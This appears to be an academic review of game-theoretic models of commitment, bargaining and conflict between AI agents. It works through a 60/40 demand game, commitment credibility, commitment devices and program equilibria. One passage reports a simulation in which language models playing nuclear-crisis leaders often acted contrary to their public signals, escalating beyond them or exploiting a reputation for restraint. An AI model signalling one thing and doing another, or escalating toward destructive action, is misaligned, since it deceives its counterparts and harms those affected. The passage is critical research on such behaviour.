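# Modelling assumptions in game-theoretic analyses of commitment and conflict between AI agents

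## The bargaining problem the models describe, and a worked example

Game-theoretic analyses of conflict between AI agents mathematically model what happens when two or more AI systems want the same thing and cannot all have it, such as computing capacity, the terms of a legal settlement, or a say in the goals of a successor they build together. Each system is a player that picks the action it expects to serve its goals best, and it may commit beforehand to how it will act. Researchers who build these models mostly want to know why capable agents that can foresee the damage a fight would do might still end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have had.

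The bargaining problem is older than AI. War destroys things, so for almost any war there ought to be a settlement that both sides would have preferred, and political scientists have long asked why states don't find it. Two sensible players can fail to settle even in a game with only four possible outcomes, so stupidity and malice are possible explanations but not necessary ones.

### Alice and Bob divide 100

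Alice and Bob are AI agents who have to divide 100 units of a resource. Each demands either 60 units (the hard demand) or 40 (the soft demand) without seeing the other's choice. If one is hard and the other soft, the demands add up to 100 and both get what they asked for. If both are soft, they split the remaining 20 units equally and get 50 each. If both are hard, the demands add up to 120, so there is no deal, and the fight that follows leaves both with nothing.

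| | Bob soft (40) | Bob hard (60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice soft (40)** | Alice 50, Bob 50 | Alice 40, Bob 60 |
| **Alice hard (60)** | Alice 60, Bob 40 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

A description like this one, which lists the players, their possible actions and what each player gets from every combination, is called a *game*. The numbers, called *payoffs*, measure how much a player values an outcome. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other available outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Three of the four cells are efficient, since moving between them only shifts payoff from one player to the other. Both players prefer any of these three to the fourth, *costly conflict*.

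A *best response* is the action that pays a player most, given what the other does. If Bob is soft, Alice gets 60 from the hard demand and 50 from the soft one, so she should be hard. If Bob is hard, she gets 0 or 40, so she should be soft. Of course she doesn't know which he will be. Suppose she gives probability *q* to his being soft. Her expected payoffs are then

- hard: 60*q*
- soft: 50*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 10*q*

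and the hard demand is better when 60*q* > 40 + 10*q*, which means *q* > 0.8. Alice should insist on 60 only if she is more than 80% sure that Bob will settle for less. The bar is that high because being hard gains her only 10 when it works and loses her 40 when it doesn't.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The example has two "pure" equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In each, one player is hard and the other is soft. Both being soft is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 10 by switching to hard. There is also a "mixed" equilibrium, in which both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens when the other player is soft 80% of the time. Both are then soft with probability 0.64, exactly one is hard with probability 0.32, and both are hard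 with probability 0.04. Each player expects 48. Together they expect 96 out of 100, because the 4% chance of conflict loses them 4 on average.

There are therefore two peaceful equilibria that favour different players, and one even-handed equilibrium with an occasional fight. The payoffs alone don't determine which of them Alice and Bob will play, and they may not play any of them. Suppose each is 90% confident that the other will be soft. Each then expects 54 from playing hard and 49 from playing soft, so both demand 60 and both get nothing. The demands were sound given what each player knew when choosing (*ex ante*), but disastrous given what happened (*ex post*).

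A *commitment* is a step by which an agent limits or fixes its own later behaviour, including by changing its goals or building a successor. A standard example, also used in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the driver in a game of Chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. If Alice fixes the hard demand and Bob learns of it in time, his best response is to take 40. Bob can do the same to her, and if both fix the hard demand before learning what the other has done, they end up in conflict.

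### Two kinds of trouble

The 60/40 game is a version of Chicken, where each driver most wants the other to swerve. People often confuse it with the more famous Prisoner's Dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a version of that game in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

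The Prisoner's Dilemma is a *collective action problem*, in which the players agree that they want 3 each but have no way of holding each other to it. Chicken is a *bargaining problem*, in which several outcomes are efficient and the players disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can easily see that a binding deal to cooperate would make them better off, because they agree on what would happen without it. In Chicken they may not agree. Suppose Alice and Bob are offered a fair coin toss between the two 60/40 splits, worth 50 to each on average. If each privately expects to get 60 by standing firm, both will turn it down. Their expectations add up to 120, so no division of the 100 available can satisfy both.

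The distinction between the two games becomes less sharp once players can commit to lotteries. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one player could hold out for a coin toss between mutual cooperation and its own lone defection. The coin toss gives that player an expected payoff of 3.5 and the other 1.5, which is still better for both than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. The players can now disagree about which efficient outcome to choose, and that disagreement makes a situation a bargaining problem, whichever game it starts from.

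### What causes costly conflict

Miscalculating the other side's demand is only one cause of conflict. The fullest list of causes is in a series of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, specifically in Clifton's post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* The list covers agents who maximise expected payoff and divides conflicts by whether they can happen in a Nash equilibrium.

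| Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| **Possible in equilibrium** | |
| Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | Alice bets that Bob is too weak to fight, and sometimes she is wrong |
| No credible commitment to a peaceful outcome | Both want a binding deal and nothing would bind them, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Indivisible prize and no lottery | Two states want one holy site and cannot draw lots for it |
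| A bad equilibrium although a good one exists | Both players make the safe, poor choice because each expects the other to |
| **Not possible in equilibrium** | |
| Miscoordination | Both aim at efficient outcomes, but at different ones |
| Fear of players who punish cooperation | An agent refuses even conditional cooperation, because it suspects the other would punish the offer |

The main part of Clifton's post names only three causes (private information, inability to commit and miscoordination), which Clifton calls exhaustive except for a few implausible edge cases. The table gives the full list from the appendix, which includes those edge cases. Clifton argues informally that the full list is exhaustive. Much of the argument is plain logic. If the players aren't in equilibrium, either each of them was playing for some efficient equilibrium or at least one was not. If they are in equilibrium,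 either an efficient equilibrium was available or none was. Only the last case, where no efficient equilibrium exists, needs mathematics, and there Clifton uses a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. It shows that when players have complete information, can make commitments conditional on each other's, and can randomise jointly, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium outcome. So if every equilibrium of a game is inefficient, the players must lack at least one of complete information, conditional commitments or joint randomisation.

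The argument mostly works, but "exhaustive" overstates what it shows. In the 60/40 game, the 4% of fights in the mixed equilibrium belong in the fourth row, since better equilibria exist, while a fight between two overconfident players belongs in the fifth. In both cases the players make hard demands and get nothing, so an observer could not tell from the event which row it belongs in. Clifton also sets the fourth row aside as unlikely, which seems too quick. The mixed equilibrium is the only one in which Alice and Bob behave alike, so it is the natural candidate when two similar agents choose independently and nothing indicates which of them should give way.

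The third row has a different problem. Clifton's appendix lists indivisibility among the causes of inefficient conflict, but a footnote claims that rational agents who fight over something indivisible are not being inefficient. Suppose the site is worth 100 to each side, each has an even chance of winning, and war reduces each side's payoff by 10. Before the war, each side expects 40. Handing over the site would give one side 0, so without a lottery there is no alternative that both prefer, and the footnote is right. After the war, the winner has 90 and the loser has −10. Both would have done better if the winner had been given the site without a fight, at 100 and 0, so the appendix is right. Clifton defines costly conflict ex post, which favours the appendix. The list has no gap here either way, but whether this row contains anything depends on whether one judges the outcome before or after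 the war.

The definitions exclude two kinds of cases. The first is a conflict that one side prefers to every settlement, which is not costly in the required sense. Clifton handles such cases separately, including pure spite and an agent that would rather punish forever than accept less than its preferred terms. The second is any conflict involving agents that don't maximise expected payoff. This exclusion may matter in practice, because Clifton warned in an earlier research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that AI systems with humans in the loop, or systems trained by evolution-like methods, may use heuristics that no utility function captures well.

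Even so, the list improves on the account it builds on, James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why rational states go to war (private information, failures of commitment, indivisible stakes). Fearon assumed that players find an efficient equilibrium if one exists. Textbooks still follow him. The review questions for *Conflict*, a section of an AI safety textbook, name shifts in power, information problems and indivisibility as factors that promote conflict. Alice and Bob can still fight even though their resource is perfectly divisible, they know each other's strength, and they expect no shift in power.

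### Why AI agents might bargain differently

AI agents might be able to show that they mean what they say more directly than human negotiators can. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that copying is normal for software, so an agent may face a copy or near-copy of itself, and that agents may be able to read each other's code. If an agent reasons that its copy will do whatever it does, then in the 60/40 game soft is worth 50 and hard is worth 0. Whether an agent ought to reason that way is a long-standing dispute in decision theory. Agents may also design their successors. Clifton describes two agents who settle a dispute by building a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

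These abilities apply to the problems in the first two rows of the table, where agents can't prove what they know or what they will do, but they don't remove miscoordination. An agent that can bind itself perfectly may still have to choose its demand before it knows the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, warns in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. Clifton suggests that modest gains in credibility might even increase the losses from conflict by emboldening agents to make threats. That may be true, but the claim rests on internal modelling at the Center that outsiders can't easily check.

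The helpful abilities may also arrive too late. Clifton writes that AI systems could become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or design successors, and that a rival could exploit the time it takes to build a more transparent successor. In the 2020 agenda, Clifton adds that AI systems lack some of the signals evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, that make human threats easier to believe.

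### From Schelling to 2026

The idea that a bargainer can gain by restricting its own options goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The 2020 agenda combined Schelling's idea of commitment with Fearon's account of war and with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's, and applied them to the case where the players are powerful AI systems.

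As a remedy for Chicken, it also proposed that agents with commitment devices commit to a split that gives each more than the mixed equilibrium would, rather than to everything or nothing. In the 60/40 game, that means any split that gives both more than 48. Clifton called the proposal brittle because it fails if the agents use different rules for choosing among such splits or estimate the payoffs differently. Like the coin toss above, it also gives someone who expects 60 no reason to accept 48 as the baseline.

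Much of the later work tries to do without an agreed baseline. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whichever strategies in a stated class they originally used. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for agreements that turn a game into another with the same strategic structure and better payoffs, and they measure how often such agreements exist in randomly generated games. One special case of a safe Pareto improvement is the surrogate goal, which is added to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on current language models. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) presents the most general recent model, which drops the requirement that agents end up in equilibrium.

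### How to judge an assumption

All of these models make false assumptions, such as that two agents can demand only 60 or 40. Pointing this out is usually not a useful criticism, because some false assumptions do no harm. The economist Milton Friedman even claimed that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. An assumption can be a claim that some factor has a negligible effect, a limit on where the theory applies, or a simplification that helps the theorist develop the theory. Mäki (2019) sorts idealisations in a similar way and includes those that serve as an early step. The same assumption, such as "there are only two agents", could be any of these, and the criticism it deserves depends on which one it is.

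The most useful test comes from the economist Dani Rodrik. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that an assumption is critical if changing it in a more realistic direction "would produce a substantive difference in the conclusion produced by the model". In his example, a minimum wage reduces employment if employers take the going wage as given, but can raise employment if they have the power to set wages. The assumption about employers is therefore critical, even if it looks harmless.

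To test how much the size of the demands matters in the 60/40 game, let the hard demand be 50 + *x* and the soft one 50 − *x*. By the same calculation as before, hard is better when the other player is soft with probability above 1 − *x*/50, and the chance of conflict in the mixed equilibrium is (*x*/50)². That chance is 1% with demands of 55 and 45, and 16% with demands of 70 and 30. Yet for every *x* between 0 and 50, there are still two peaceful equilibria that favour different players. The conclusion that Alice and Bob have something to quarrel about therefore doesn't depend on the size of the demands, but the conclusion that they will fight 4% of the time does.

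So an assumption is critical only relative to a conclusion, and which conclusion matters depends on what the model is for. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, attribute to Rodrik a version of this view, that several models of one target can be acceptable, each more useful for a different purpose. Models in the literature on AI conflict serve roughly three purposes.

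*Predicting* how often AI agents will fight requires nearly every part of the model to be approximately right. In the example, the chance of conflict is 4% if both players are in the mixed equilibrium and 100% if each is 90% sure that the other will yield. Because the result depends so much on beliefs, no forecast is reliable without separate evidence about what the agents believe.

A proof that something is *possible* can rest on much less realistic assumptions. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents who jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the whole service. Each agent cares almost entirely about the overall result but gets a small bonus for being the one who did less. Each therefore wants to go slightly lower than the other, and the only equilibrium is 0 for both. Real services don't look much like this, but one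 coherent counterexample is enough to show that aligning each agent almost perfectly with human aims doesn't guarantee a good joint outcome. It doesn't show how common such cases are. Similarly, the theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows only that well-equipped agents *can* reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, though people sometimes read it as showing that they will.

*Designing a remedy* is the most awkward case. The remedy has to work on the agents that exist, so a false assumption can make it fail, but the designer may be able to make the assumption true. For example, a surrogate goal deflects a threat only if the threatener believes that the agent cares about the surrogate. That would be a doubtful premise in a forecast, but an engineer can treat it as a requirement to meet. The Center on Long-Term Risk accordingly marks which assumptions are "load-bearing" for avoiding a given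 risk or for making a given solution work, and uses a dashed arrow in its diagram where it can't tell.

DiGiovanni makes a bolder judgement of the same kind. The 2026 model leaves out private information and partially credible commitments. DiGiovanni accepts that both will exist, but doesn't expect them to make a qualitative difference to the most promising interventions, such as safe Pareto improvements. In Musgrave's terms, this is a negligibility assumption, made for designing interventions. It could be right for that purpose and still be badly wrong if someone uses the model to forecast.

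## Whether a commitment binds and is believed

DiGiovanni leaves out partially credible commitments, as do most models of conflict between AI agents. In these models, an agent that commits to a demand keeps to it, and the other agent knows this. Once Alice has committed to the hard demand, Bob can take 40 or get nothing.

That assumption combines three properties, and a commitment can have one without the others. The commitment *binds* if Alice will stay hard when the time comes. Bob can *verify* it if he can tell a binding commitment from a pretended one. He *observes it in time* if he learns of it before he has fixed his own demand. The driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car needs all three. He must have no spare wheel, and the other driver must see the wheel go and recognise it as the real one before throwing out his own.

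Suppose Alice announces that she has locked in 60, and Bob assigns probability *r* to this being true. If she is bluffing, she will be soft. Bob should be hard only if he is more than 80% sure that she will be soft, so he should give way and let her have her 60 once *r* exceeds 0.2. But if an unverifiable announcement is enough to make Bob give way, Alice will make it even when she has locked in nothing, and Bob will learn nothing from hearing it. Verification prevents this because Bob can then tell a real commitment from a bluff.

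Bad timing alone can produce the incompatible demands that the Center on Long-Term Risk warns about. If two AIs, Alice and Bob, each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either can verify what the other has done, both commitments bind and conflict follows. Alice could add an escape clause, demanding 60% unless she finds that Bob has also locked in 60%. But if Bob can see the clause, he can lock in 60% and get it. The Center points out that an agent who foresees this may prefer to commit without the clause.

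### Ways to write a commitment into a game

The simplest way to model a binding commitment is to delete actions, so that a committed Alice no longer has the soft demand among her options. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 model by Renou in which players first restrict themselves to some of their actions and then play. Ruling out a threat can make cooperation possible. Deleting actions doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who deletes "defect" gets exploited. It also doesn't settle whether Alice or Bob gets 60. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) notes a general result that if commitments are certain to succeed, free and permanent, every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome once players can commit. Alice and Bob would therefore still have both peaceful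 equilibria and still disagree over which one to play.

Another method changes the payoffs. Suppose Alice posts a deposit that she loses if she accepts less than 60. If Bob holds to his hard demand, she gets 0 by standing firm and 40 minus the deposit by giving way, so the deposit binds her only if it is larger than 40. With a deposit of 30 she would still rather give way, and Bob will know this if he knows the size of the deposit. Deleting the soft demand is equivalent to making the deposit infinitely large, so it leaves out the question of whether the penalty is large enough for the stakes.

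Bargaining theorists mostly model commitment as a cost of backing down. The chapter *Commitment Tactics* (2009) gives Schelling's example of union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 and stir up their members to insist on $2. The officials can still settle for $1.60, but they will have to answer to the members. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each player claims a share and can later revoke the claim at a cost. Under certain assumptions about the costs, there is one equilibrium, in which there is no conflict and a player's share rises with their own marginal cost of revoking. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, when the costs are known and nothing about revoking is random, commitments typically affect only how the players divide what they are bargaining over.

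In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the cost of backing down grows with the amount conceded, which develops an idea from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Players announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each player either sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer and incurs the cost. If both stick, they start again with new demands.

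Suppose that in a single round Alice and Bob have each demanded 60 out of 100, and that giving way carries a penalty of *k* per unit conceded. If Bob sticks to his demand, Alice gets 40 − 20*k* by giving way and 0 by sticking to hers, so her demand binds her only if *k* is above 2. Now set *k* to 1, so that she would give way, and let Bob raise his demand to *z*. Alice would then concede *z* − 40, and giving way would get her (100 − *z*) − (*z* − 40) = 140 − 2*z*. If *z* is above 70, this is negative and she sticks. Bob's higher demand has made hers binding, an effect that a model cannot capture if it simply stipulates that Alice is committed.

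Crawford's model of 1982 also has a cost of backing down, but each player's cost is private information. Bob therefore sees some chance that Alice's commitment will fail, because her cost may be low. Dutta (2011) summarises Crawford's result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*: if high costs are improbable, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Players can also revoke their commitments in Muthoo's model but never end in impasse, so the conflict in Crawford's model comes from uncertainty about the cost.

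### Commitments that sometimes fail

The 60/40 game can include the chance that a commitment fails. Each player may try to commit to the hard demand, and each attempt fails with probability *q*. A player who doesn't try, or whose attempt fails, is soft.

If Bob doesn't try to commit, Alice gains by trying, since she gets 60 instead of 50 whenever she succeeds. If Bob does try, he is soft with probability *q*, so by the earlier calculation Alice gains by trying only if *q* exceeds 0.8. Above 0.8, trying to commit is *dominant*, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. Both players therefore try, and both succeed, causing conflict, with probability (1 − *q*)². Below 0.8, the game is Chicken again, with two peaceful equilibria in which only one player tries to commit, and a mixed equilibrium in which both sometimes try. The chance of conflict in the mixed equilibrium is 4% whatever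 *q* is, because players try less often when attempts are more reliable.

The result depends heavily on the size of the demands. For demands of 50 + *x* and 50 − *x*, the threshold is again 1 − *x*/50. At 90 and 10, the threshold is 0.2, and just above it the players fight almost 64% of the time. If the hard demand is for everything, the threshold is zero. The right-hand column below shows that case, with a cost of 1 unit for each attempt.

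| Chance that a commitment fails | Chance of conflict, demands of 60 and 40 | Chance of conflict, demands of 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% or 4% | 0% or 96% |
| 10% | 0% or 4% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% or 4% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |

Where a cell has two figures, the higher one belongs to the mixed equilibrium.

The right-hand column jumps between the first and second rows because a small chance of failure gives both players a reason to attempt commitment. If Bob has certainly committed to taking everything, Alice gets nothing whether she commits or not, so she does better by not spending the unit. If his commitment has a 10% chance of failing, having her own demand in place for that case is worth 4.5 units to her, more than the attempt costs. Bob reasons in the same way, so both attempt to commit, and both succeed 81% of the time.

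Ellingsen and Miettinen found this pattern in 2008 in a more general model, where players can demand any share and attempt a commitment at a small cost. If attempts never fail, one side can take everything without conflict. If attempts can fail and the cost is low enough, both sides must attempt incompatible commitments. Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, point to a further condition, that players can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin.

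Clifton's suggestion that a modest gain in credibility could worsen conflict holds in both columns, at least where commitments are initially unreliable. If the chance that a commitment holds rises from 5% to 15%, the chance of conflict rises from 0.25% to 2.25%. This happens because more threats hold, even though the agents make exactly as many as before. With moderate demands, the chance of conflict rises no higher than 4% as long as the players are in equilibrium. With extreme demands, it keeps rising until commitments are almost perfectly reliable, and only then does a peaceful equilibrium appear.

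So the assumption of full credibility is critical when agents can demand nearly everything, but fairly harmless in the 60/40 game unless commitments fail most of the time. DiGiovanni's decision to leave out partial credibility is easier to accept for interventions that don't themselves need binding commitments than for safe Pareto improvements, which usually do.

Two extensions change the consequences of failure. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random and players can make new ones. The players begin with incompatible demands and settle when one commitment decays, so the loss comes from delay. Faster decay makes the terms more equal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg) studies larger groups whose members declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold. If everyone must consent to a deal, efficient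 equilibria exist only when such declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient.

### Seeing a commitment imperfectly

In 1995 Kyle Bagwell studied games in which the second player sees the first player's move with a small chance of error. Suppose Alice moves first and Bob receives a report of her demand that is wrong 1% of the time. If the report were perfect, Alice could count on 60, because Bob would answer a hard demand with a soft one. With the 1% error, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice makes a soft demand and Bob makes a hard one whatever the report. Bob is certain that Alice's demand is soft, so he treats any report of a hard demand as an error, and because he ignores the report, Alice gains nothing by making a hard demand. Bagwell showed that if every report is possible after every move, the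 pure-strategy equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the game in which both players move at once, so moving first may still help Alice but is not guaranteed to.

In some games the advantage disappears from the pure equilibria. Suppose locking in the hard demand reduces Alice's payoff by 12. If Bob sees her choice perfectly, she locks it in, since 60 − 12 = 48 is better than the 40 she would get by letting Bob be hard. If they move simultaneously, she never does, because the soft demand gives her more whatever Bob chooses (50 rather than 48 if he is soft, and 40 rather than −12 if he is hard). By Bagwell's argument, even the slightest noise in what Bob sees leaves a single pure equilibrium, in which she gets 40.

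Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that this result depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. With the 1% error, Alice locks in the hard demand about 96% of the time in one such equilibrium. Bob is soft after a "hard" report and hard about 22% of the time after a "soft" report. Because Alice is occasionally soft, Bob learns something from the report and has reason to act on it. Alice's expected payoff is 47.9, which approaches 48 as the error shrinks. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that noisy games have such equilibria close to the outcome under perfect observation, and they gave a theory of equilibrium selection that favours these equilibria.

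The mixed equilibrium requires a lot of fine tuning, but one can doubt Bagwell's conclusion without relying on it. In Bagwell's argument, Bob ignores a 99% accurate report because he was already certain what Alice would do. If Bob instead had ordinary doubts, then by Bayes' rule he should ignore a "hard" report only if he was already more than 99.7% sure that she would be soft. Two AI agents meeting for the first time are unlikely to be that sure of each other. Small errors in observation therefore probably matter much less for what real agents would do than for proofs that the first mover must win.

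### Whether AI agents could meet the assumption

Anni Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) classifies the commitment mechanisms that AI systems might use and describes their practical problems. The more optimistic proposals rely on things that humans can't do. Agents could build successors, and Clifton suggests that they could also copy themselves and let a counterpart examine the copy until it understands which commitments are in place.

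Other proposals use existing technology. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. Alice could place her claim to the resource in a contract that accepts nothing below 60. A *succinct cryptographic proof* lets a checker confirm that somebody ran a given computation correctly without repeating it. Trusted hardware runs a program that the hardware's owner cannot interfere with. In *attestation*, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that blockchain devices already coordinate trading programs that face determined opponents, with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

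Proofs and attestation establish which program is running. If the program is a short contract, Bob can read it and see that Alice will refuse 40. If it is a large neural network, he knows its billions of parameters but still can't tell what Alice will do when he bargains hard. He also needs to know the network's instructions, because the same network may bargain quite differently with a different prompt. Inspecting one copy doesn't help him if a different copy does the bargaining, or if Alice has kept an uncommitted copy that can overrule the one he inspected. Clifton raises the possibility that no technology can solve some of these problems, because what decides a complex agent's willingness to fight may be so hard to summarise that the only way to find out is to run resource-intensive simulations of the agent.

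The proofs also take a lot of computation. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that existing methods could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. They expected better software and hardware to reduce the slowdown. Most working systems instead watch for violations and punish them, which works like the deposit and has the same weakness. A penalty of 50 that is ample when 100 units are at stake is far too small if the resource turns out to be worth ten times as much. Sun and colleagues make this point about payoffs with rare extreme values and mention a $20 million loss caused by such a mismatch.

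The devices can also change who sees what, and when. Whoever orders the transactions on a blockchain sees them before they take effect and can make their own move first. Sun and colleagues expect agents to exploit such weaknesses, for instance by jamming the network so that a rival's commitment doesn't arrive. If an agent proves its parameters through an intermediary, someone may have bribed the intermediary. Several of the paper's authors work for blockchain organisations and recommend further research on their own technology, but the paper is more persuasive because it mostly lists ways the technology fails.

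Zhu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring agents to disclose less. Each agent proposes an action, everyone sees the proposals, and the resulting plan binds only if every agent accepts it. No agent has to reveal how it makes its decisions, and incompatible commitments can't arise. Something still has to enforce the accepted plan, and in their experiments the simulated environment does this. Alice and Bob would also still have to agree on a plan, and they won't if each expects 60 from holding out.

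The assumption is therefore most plausible for narrow commitments about things a contract can control, such as money or access to computers. Refusing an offer is easy to automate, but a threat to cause damage later depends on someone being able and willing to carry it out, which the contract cannot control.

### Whether language models do what they announce

Without a commitment device, an announcement is only as reliable as the announcer's habits. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) measured those habits in Project Kahn, a set of simulated nuclear crises. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, from a ladder of 30 options ranging from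 surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal.

Overall they matched about 70% of the time, with rates of 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude's rate changed sharply as the crisis escalated. Payne scored the escalation ladder up to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models saw only verbal descriptions, not the scores.

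| Level of escalation | Claude did what it signalled | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude's opponents had its past behaviour in memory and still didn't adjust to the pattern.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended instead on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it signalled restraint, practised it, and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. Payne describes one game in which it showed restraint for 18 turns, then exploited that reputation by launching a nuclear attack on the 19th. This is a weaker example of a broken promise than it looks, because on the 19th turn GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear campaign at level 725 and chose exactly that. The simulator, which sometimes escalates a move to imitate accidents, raised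 it to 1,000.

Payne's claim that high mutual credibility sped up conflict also has little support. Claude and GPT-5.2 each played one game against itself, and both sides had high credibility in both games. Claude's game ended in 7 turns, but GPT-5.2's ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing.

More importantly, the signals were not commitments in the sense that the bargaining models require, because the AI agents had no way to bind themselves. Both sides also chose their signals and actions independently on each turn, so a signal could influence the opponent only on later turns. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable", so some of the mismatches between signals and actions may just reflect the agents following their prompts.

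When commitments are enforced, the results look more peaceful. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a split, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should insist on €10, but responders mostly committed to about half. In another version, both could commit at the same time, which should make conflict more likely, but both sides again settled around half. In the late rounds of both versions, almost none of the money was lost, while responders still rejected many offers in the game without commitments. An equal split is an obvious point of agreement for people dividing a small sum, and Chlaß and Miettinen think that a concern for equal opportunity also played a part. AI agents may or may not share that concern.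 Zhu and colleagues found that learning agents using their enforced joint plans earned more in several social dilemmas than agents trained by other methods.

Payne's percentages are a poor forecast for later systems. Newer models have already replaced the three in the study, and GPT-5.2's behaviour differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which lists Project Kahn among the settings it might use for its own tests, also considers it unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer. Claude's opponents had difficulty because its behaviour at low stakes was a bad guide to its behaviour at high stakes. That difficulty is more likely to last, because anyone who tries to verify a later agent's commitments by observing it will mostly see it act at low stakes. If a contract or attested code fixes the agent's demand, its past behaviour matters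 much less, and Bob has to worry about the contract or code instead.

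## Commitments written as programs that read each other

A contract that demands 60 whatever happens is about the simplest code Alice could commit to. She could also commit to a program that reads Bob's program and only then settles on a demand. The standard model of such commitments comes from a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz, which turns any ordinary game into a *program game*:

1. Each player writes a program and submits it without having seen the other's.
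2. Each program receives the text of the other program as input.
3. Both programs run, and each outputs an action in the original game.
4. The players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which the programs are the strategies.

### Cooperating only with a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and both players get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and the most he can get against a defector is 1. Alice is in the same position, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

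In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob should defect because his choice has no effect on Alice's. Here his choice of program affects what Alice's program does, so that argument fails. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. A player facing one of them can't get more than 1.

The cooperative equilibrium is fragile. If Bob has the same idea as Alice but names a variable differently, the texts don't match and both players get 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) worry in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programmers from different communities might write slightly different versions and end up defecting against each other. To avoid this, the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which would already require solving most of their coordination problem.

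### Proofs and simulations

A sturdier program bases its choice on how the other program will behave, regardless of how that program is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC checks every proof up to *k* characters long for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when the other program is certain to cooperate too.

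When two DUPOCs meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is much less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that both searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

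Two DUPOCs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which Critch extended in 2019 to reasoners with limited computation. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The statement "both DUPOCs cooperate" meets this condition because both programs are designed to find any short proof of it and then cooperate.

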